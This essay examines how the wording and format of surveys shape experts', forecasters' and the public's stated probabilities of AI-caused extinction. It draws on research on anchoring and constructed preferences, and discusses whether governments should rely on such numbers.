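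Putting numbers next to probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence scale. People's interpretations matched the official meaning 66 percent of the time when the text included the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", compared with 32 percent when they saw no guidelines. Letting readers look up the ranges by clicking or hovering over the word made little difference.

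These experiments tested how people interpret stated risks, whereas survey respondents have to express their own opinion as a word or a number. When a form prints both, respondents can choose by either one. Giving a random half of the Harvard audience a form with only the numbers would have shown how many people were choosing by the word.

### Calling a catastrophe plausible

Some surveys ask whether a disaster is plausible or possible, which is a weaker claim than any particular percentage. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the branch of AI concerned with language. They asked whether respondents agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI "could cause a catastrophe this century" at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent of the 327 respondents agreed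 and 64 percent disagreed.

The claim has two hedges, "plausible" and "could." Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could agree with it, and someone who put it at 2 percent could disagree because she reserves "plausible" for things she half expects. The 36 percent who agreed therefore aren't the share of people who put the chance above any particular probability.

Only about a third of the language researchers thought a disaster on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, but at least half of the AI researchers surveyed a year later gave a probability of 5 percent or more to extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The plausibility question should have drawn more agreement, because anyone who gives a catastrophe a substantial probability should also call it plausible.

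Several differences could explain this. Only about 5 percent of the language researchers invited took part, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the phrase "decisions made by AI" leaves out people who use AI as a weapon. The format may also matter. A researcher who thinks the idea is science fiction can tick "disagree", but she might enter a small round number if asked for a percentage.

People can also agree with two vague statements that seem to conflict. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. He found that 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both, though a newspaper could report either figure alone. Agreeing with both is not necessarily a contradiction,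 since someone could put the risk at 1 percent, think it deserves serious work, and think that people who put it at 50 percent overstate it.

Some respondents may have tended to agree with whatever they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Rethink Priorities guarded against a related problem by asking people both whether they agreed with the 2023 sentence and whether they supported it, in random order. It found that 59 percent agreed and 58 percent supported it, but both questions presented the same favourable sentence. A better test would give half the sample an opposing sentence, such as "The risk of extinction from AI is too remote to be a global priority."

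### Asking without mentioning extinction

All these questions mention extinction or catastrophe, whereas an open question leaves respondents to bring it up themselves. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers who had recently published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the survey in June and July 2024 and first reported on it in 2025. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, putting some answers into as many as three.

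Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers, or about 126 people. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

The 3.4 percent depends partly on how the team drew the categories, since they counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately. If nobody was counted in more than one of the three, the total would be 8.4 percent. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic might have been counted under "malicious use". But one answer in that category came from someone who explicitly said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence. Under any reasonable sorting, extinction would remain a minority concern and no single worry would dominate.

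O'Donovan and colleagues think the finding corrects the emphasis on extinction in media and policy. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. An article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

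That conclusion doesn't follow, because the question let people name only the thing that worried them most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation because she already sees it every day. The 3.4 percent is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, or even 20 percent.

AI Impacts also criticises the London survey's response rate, which it gives as 4 percent, against 15 percent for its own survey. The London team reports 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 99,516 people they emailed, 5,318 (5.3 percent) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 (4.3 percent). The low response rate matters less for the contrast between the two surveys than the wording does, since neither group is likely to be so unrepresentative that a tenth of its members would otherwise have named extinction first.

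### What a prompt adds and what an open question misses

About 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. A later open question in the same survey asked for their biggest concerns about generative AI, and Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted the 134 answers by hand. Nine were about extinction and 44 were about job losses. Few students wrote about extinction even though they had recently read the word in the earlier question. The open question was optional and covered only generative AI, but neither fact seems likely to explain the gap between 40 percent and 7 percent.

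The public shows the same contrast. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. The question already mentioned extinction, so respondents had to supply only the causes. In a 2023 review of American polls, AI Impacts found that most people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, while fewer than 1 percent named AI as the most important political issue.

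Naming a danger in a question makes every respondent consider it, including people who would have forgotten it. It also suggests that someone thinks the danger is worth asking about, and it draws answers from people who had no opinion. Grace and colleagues gave researchers a list of 11 worrying scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. For each scenario, more than 30 percent of the researchers said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Most respondents can't have spent much time worrying about all 11.

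An open question avoids suggesting answers, but it mostly measures what comes to mind first, which favors harms that are familiar, recent or easy to describe in a few words. The answers also don't show whether a person has considered extinction and dismissed it or has never thought about it. Misinformation still ranked high with both methods, third in the open answers and first in the list of scenarios, where 86 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The method seems to affect the share of people who appear worried about a given harm more than it affects the order of their worries.

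The two kinds of question would be most informative together, with the open one first. Researchers could then compare the probabilities from people who had raised extinction themselves with those from people who had not. If the second group still gave a median of 5 percent, much of that figure would come from people who had not been thinking about extinction until the survey mentioned it. One obstacle is that someone has to read and sort the open answers. The London team tried software for this and found it unhelpful, and Rethink Priorities left an open question about extinction out of a large poll because it would have taken too much time and money.

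## Whether respondents report a belief or construct an answer

Some of the researchers who gave AI Impacts a probability of extinction may never have considered the question before taking the survey. Their answers could have come from at least three sources, and we would expect repeating or rewording the question to have different effects for each.

### A stored probability

People may already have a probability in mind and report it with some error, because they round, misread the question or mistype. If these errors are as likely to raise an answer as lower it, they cancel out in a large group, so two random groups of a thousand people who answer equivalent questions should give nearly the same average.

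### A vague belief

Narayanan and Kapoor observe in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the theory behind scoring rules treats a forecaster's true belief as a single value, when it tends to be a wide range. A forecaster who wants a good score should report the mean of that range, though the median may be closer to what we would call her belief.

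The mean and median of the probabilities a person considers plausible can be very far apart. Suppose a graduate thinks the chance of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 6 percent, 1 in 30 million or 1 in a billion. The mean is 2 percent and the median is 1 in 30 million, which are the typical answers college graduates gave in the percentage box and the "1 in X" blank. If the box prompted her to give the mean and the blank prompted her to give the median, she could have given both answers without changing her mind. I chose the numbers to fit these answers, and there is no evidence that many graduates thought this way.

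Someone who can weigh the possibilities like this has a single probability, since under the rules of probability she should use the mean. Philosophers who defend imprecise credence are thinking of people who can't weigh them. They represent such a person's belief by a set of probabilities, none favoured over the others. On one common rule, she is required to accept a bet only if it is favourable under every probability in the set.

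Critics object that a person who holds a range of probabilities could turn down a guaranteed gain. For example, she might be offered one bet that wins £12 if a bill becomes law and loses £10 if it doesn't, and another with the results reversed. If her range runs from 20 to 80 percent, each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in it. A rule that lets her refuse any such bet lets her refuse both, even though together they would pay her £2 whatever happened. Defenders can reply that she should judge the two bets as a pair if she knows that both are on offer. Whichever side is right, a survey with one answer box makes her pick one number, and her belief gives her no reason to pick one number in the range over another.

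### A constructed answer

A respondent may have no probability of AI catastrophe, exact or vague, until someone asks. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes something similar for political opinions. It assumes that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and answer a question by averaging whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Which ones do depends partly on luck and partly on what the person has thought about recently.

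One teacher interviewed in May strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

The same process could produce a probability. Suppose a researcher has heard five things about AI, which suggest risks of 0, 0, 1, 10 and 30 percent, and she answers the question by averaging whichever two come to mind. Her answer could range from 0 to 20 percent. If the question mentions losing control of AI, and the thing that suggested 30 percent was about loss of control, her answer is more likely to be near the top of that range.

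Zaller and Feldman tested the idea by asking people what had gone through their minds as they answered. The correlation between these comments and the answers averaged about 0.7. It was only about 0.4 when people gave their thoughts before answering, as we would expect if some of the later comments were justifications. They attribute much of that difference to errors in recording the answers, and they accept that the correlations alone don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

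Psychologists reached a similar view of preferences. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. In the best-known experiments, which Slovic began with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second, even though choosing and pricing should reveal the same preference.

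The table shows how the three accounts differ.

| What a researcher could do | Stored probability | Vague belief | Constructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person the same question months later | Small changes around one value | Any value in her range | Depends on what comes to mind, unless she remembers her answer |
| Put equivalent questions to random groups | Same average, apart from chance | Averages can differ, within people's ranges | Averages can differ by any amount |
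| Ask for the lowest and highest probability she finds reasonable, then reword the question | Narrow range, which the new answer falls inside | Wide range, which the new answer falls inside | New answer can fall outside the range |

The test in the last row would best distinguish a vague belief from a constructed answer, but none of the main surveys of AI risk has included such a test.

### Which results fit which account

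The timing questions are the clearest evidence against the idea that respondents report probabilities they already hold. Random groups of researchers were asked in equivalent formats when the chance would reach 50 percent, and their answers were 17 years apart. Errors that cancel out can't cause that gap. The college graduates' drop from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million is far larger, but its causes are less clear.

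The steady 5 percent median in 2016, 2022 and 2023 may be some evidence of stored probabilities, but individual answers can change while the group's median stays the same. Zaller and Feldman reported a survey that asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 whether to cooperate with Russia or get tougher. About 41 percent favoured cooperation in January and 43 percent in June, but only half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. If AI researchers construct their answers from similar considerations each time, the same question should keep producing a similar median.

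Four months of debate changed few minds in the tournament, which also looks like evidence that respondents hold real beliefs. Field found something similar when he had AI experts read one of four texts, including a vivid account of near-term danger and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their agreement with statements about AI risk shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so he could have missed any difference between the texts that wasn't large. He also measured agreement, which may be steadier than probabilities.

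AI Impacts calls its finding robust because four similar questions had medians of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. The means varied more than the medians. All four questions asked for percentages, so the similar medians don't show how people would answer in another format.

None of the three accounts explains every result. I think vague beliefs and constructed answers together explain most of them, with the researcher's question determining where in a wide range the answer falls.

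### How steady answers can have an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students some products and asked whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then gave the most they would pay for each. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

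Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. If someone would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, a price of $25 doesn't settle whether she should buy it. She chooses for whatever reason, remembers the choice, and makes later answers consistent with it. For example, if she has decided that the ordinary wine is worth $25, she will value a better wine at more than that.

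Later experiments tested whether the effect of the starting point wears off. In one, 44 students named the payment they would need to listen to each of three unpleasant noises. Before each noise they considered a suggested payment, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for others. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three figures, but the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though they had just seen a suggestion of 10.

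In another experiment, 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to be paid to hear a noise. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents never converged with those that had considered $1. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups.

Probabilities of extinction could behave in the same way. A forecaster whose first answer is a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 will give a lower probability for 2050 and a higher one for a catastrophe that some people survive. She will pass every nesting test, and may give the same answers a year later. All of this could also be true if she had started at 0.01 percent. Discussion may only make a group converge on a shared starting point, as bidding did. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians from the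 2022 tournament will anchor later forecasters, so that estimates converge without new evidence.

The evidence for this account is mixed, because other researchers have struggled to repeat the price results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. In another replication, Maniadis and colleagues found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that this replication was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none, since its margin of error extended to 0.64.

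Anchoring is more reliable when people estimate facts than when they state preferences. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that a project with 36 samples found stronger anchoring on factual questions than the original studies had. A probability of extinction is a judgement about the world, so the results on factual questions are probably a better guide to it than the results on preferences.

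It is less certain whether an arbitrary first answer lasts. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they reached a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. A first number may therefore have the most influence on people who keep a record of it or have defended it in public, as forecasters in tournaments do.

### How much we know about each group

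According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers think people construct their preferences when they are new to an area. If the same is true of probabilities, we should expect the public's answers to be the least settled.

**The public.** The graduates' answers are the most direct evidence that the probability of extinction people give depends on the format of the question. But they come from one study, in which the answer blank and the list of examples changed together. I still think most of these people had no definite number in mind, because no stored probability could plausibly have produced both answers.

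For AI researchers, the evidence about timing is strong, since they gave different dates in answer to equivalent questions in repeated surveys with random assignment. For extinction, randomized surveys have tested only changes in how the event is described, which moved the mean by about three percentage points. Nobody has published a test of the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI safety researchers report a belief or construct an answer. The two 2021 surveys differed in too many ways to compare, and no experiment has randomly assigned different wordings to these researchers. They have thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but many of Bensinger's respondents described their own numbers as unstable.

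People who have built careers around a danger may be the least easily influenced. In a later paper, Zaller concedes that his theory overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape, and these people may well hold attitudes of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that giving a high probability has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Someone who does this may have a clear belief and report a different one.

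Superforecasters' estimates changed little during debate, and they adjust their answers sensibly to the date in the question. But two of them gave overall estimates for Carlsmith's scenario far above what their estimates for its six steps implied. We also don't know whether practice with small probabilities would protect them from the effect of the "1 in X" format.

### Should governments use these numbers?

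Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a theory, or from personal judgement. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no similar record or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is on events this rare.

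They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a speculative probability isn't enough to justify, for example, stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its benefits and harms, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

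We can test this reply with rough numbers. Suppose a safety measure would cut the probability of extinction from AI by a tenth, and we count only the 8 billion people alive today, at $1 million each. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion, so the measure is worth $800 trillion multiplied by the probability of extinction.

| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above | Graduates, "1 in X" (1 in 30 million) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
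|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 80,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | No | No | Yes |

A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the $10 billion measure is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 80,000, so AI Impacts is right to that extent. But the decision implies only that the risk is on one side of a threshold, and that threshold depends on how well the measure works and how we value lives. Having to guess also doesn't make a survey's median a good guess.

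Choosing only policies that would help even if the risk were negligible amounts to treating the risk as zero when deciding whether to act, because it rules out any measure whose sole benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction, however cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this recommendation by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable view about freedom, but it doesn't follow from probability estimates being unreliable. A reader, Aryeh Englander, raised a related problem in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it?

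Rankings or rough orders of magnitude may be reliable even if exact figures aren't, and rankings do seem fairly stable. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students with high social security numbers demanded an average of $5.76 to hear a noise, and those with low ones $3.55. But the two groups ranked the noise similarly in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. The graduates' answers showed much the same pattern, since AI made up a similar share of the total extinction risk they estimated in both formats.

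A ranking could help a government divide a fixed budget between dangers. It can't show how large the budget should be, because the ranking would stay the same if every probability were a thousand times smaller.

The order of magnitude of a stated probability is less reliable. The graduates' answers moved by almost six orders of magnitude. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. These disagreements hardly matter for the $10 billion measure, since nearly all the experts' estimates are above 1 in 80,000, but they determine whether the $10 trillion measure is justified. The main unknown for the $10 billion measure is whether experts would also give answers below the threshold if they had to fill in a "1 in X" blank.

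Even a reliable probability might not be the one a government needs. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an estimate of the danger from asteroids can leave out human action, but AI exists only because people build it. Forecasters must therefore assume something about how hard people will try to make it safe. If someone says 1 percent because she expects strict regulation, her answer doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.
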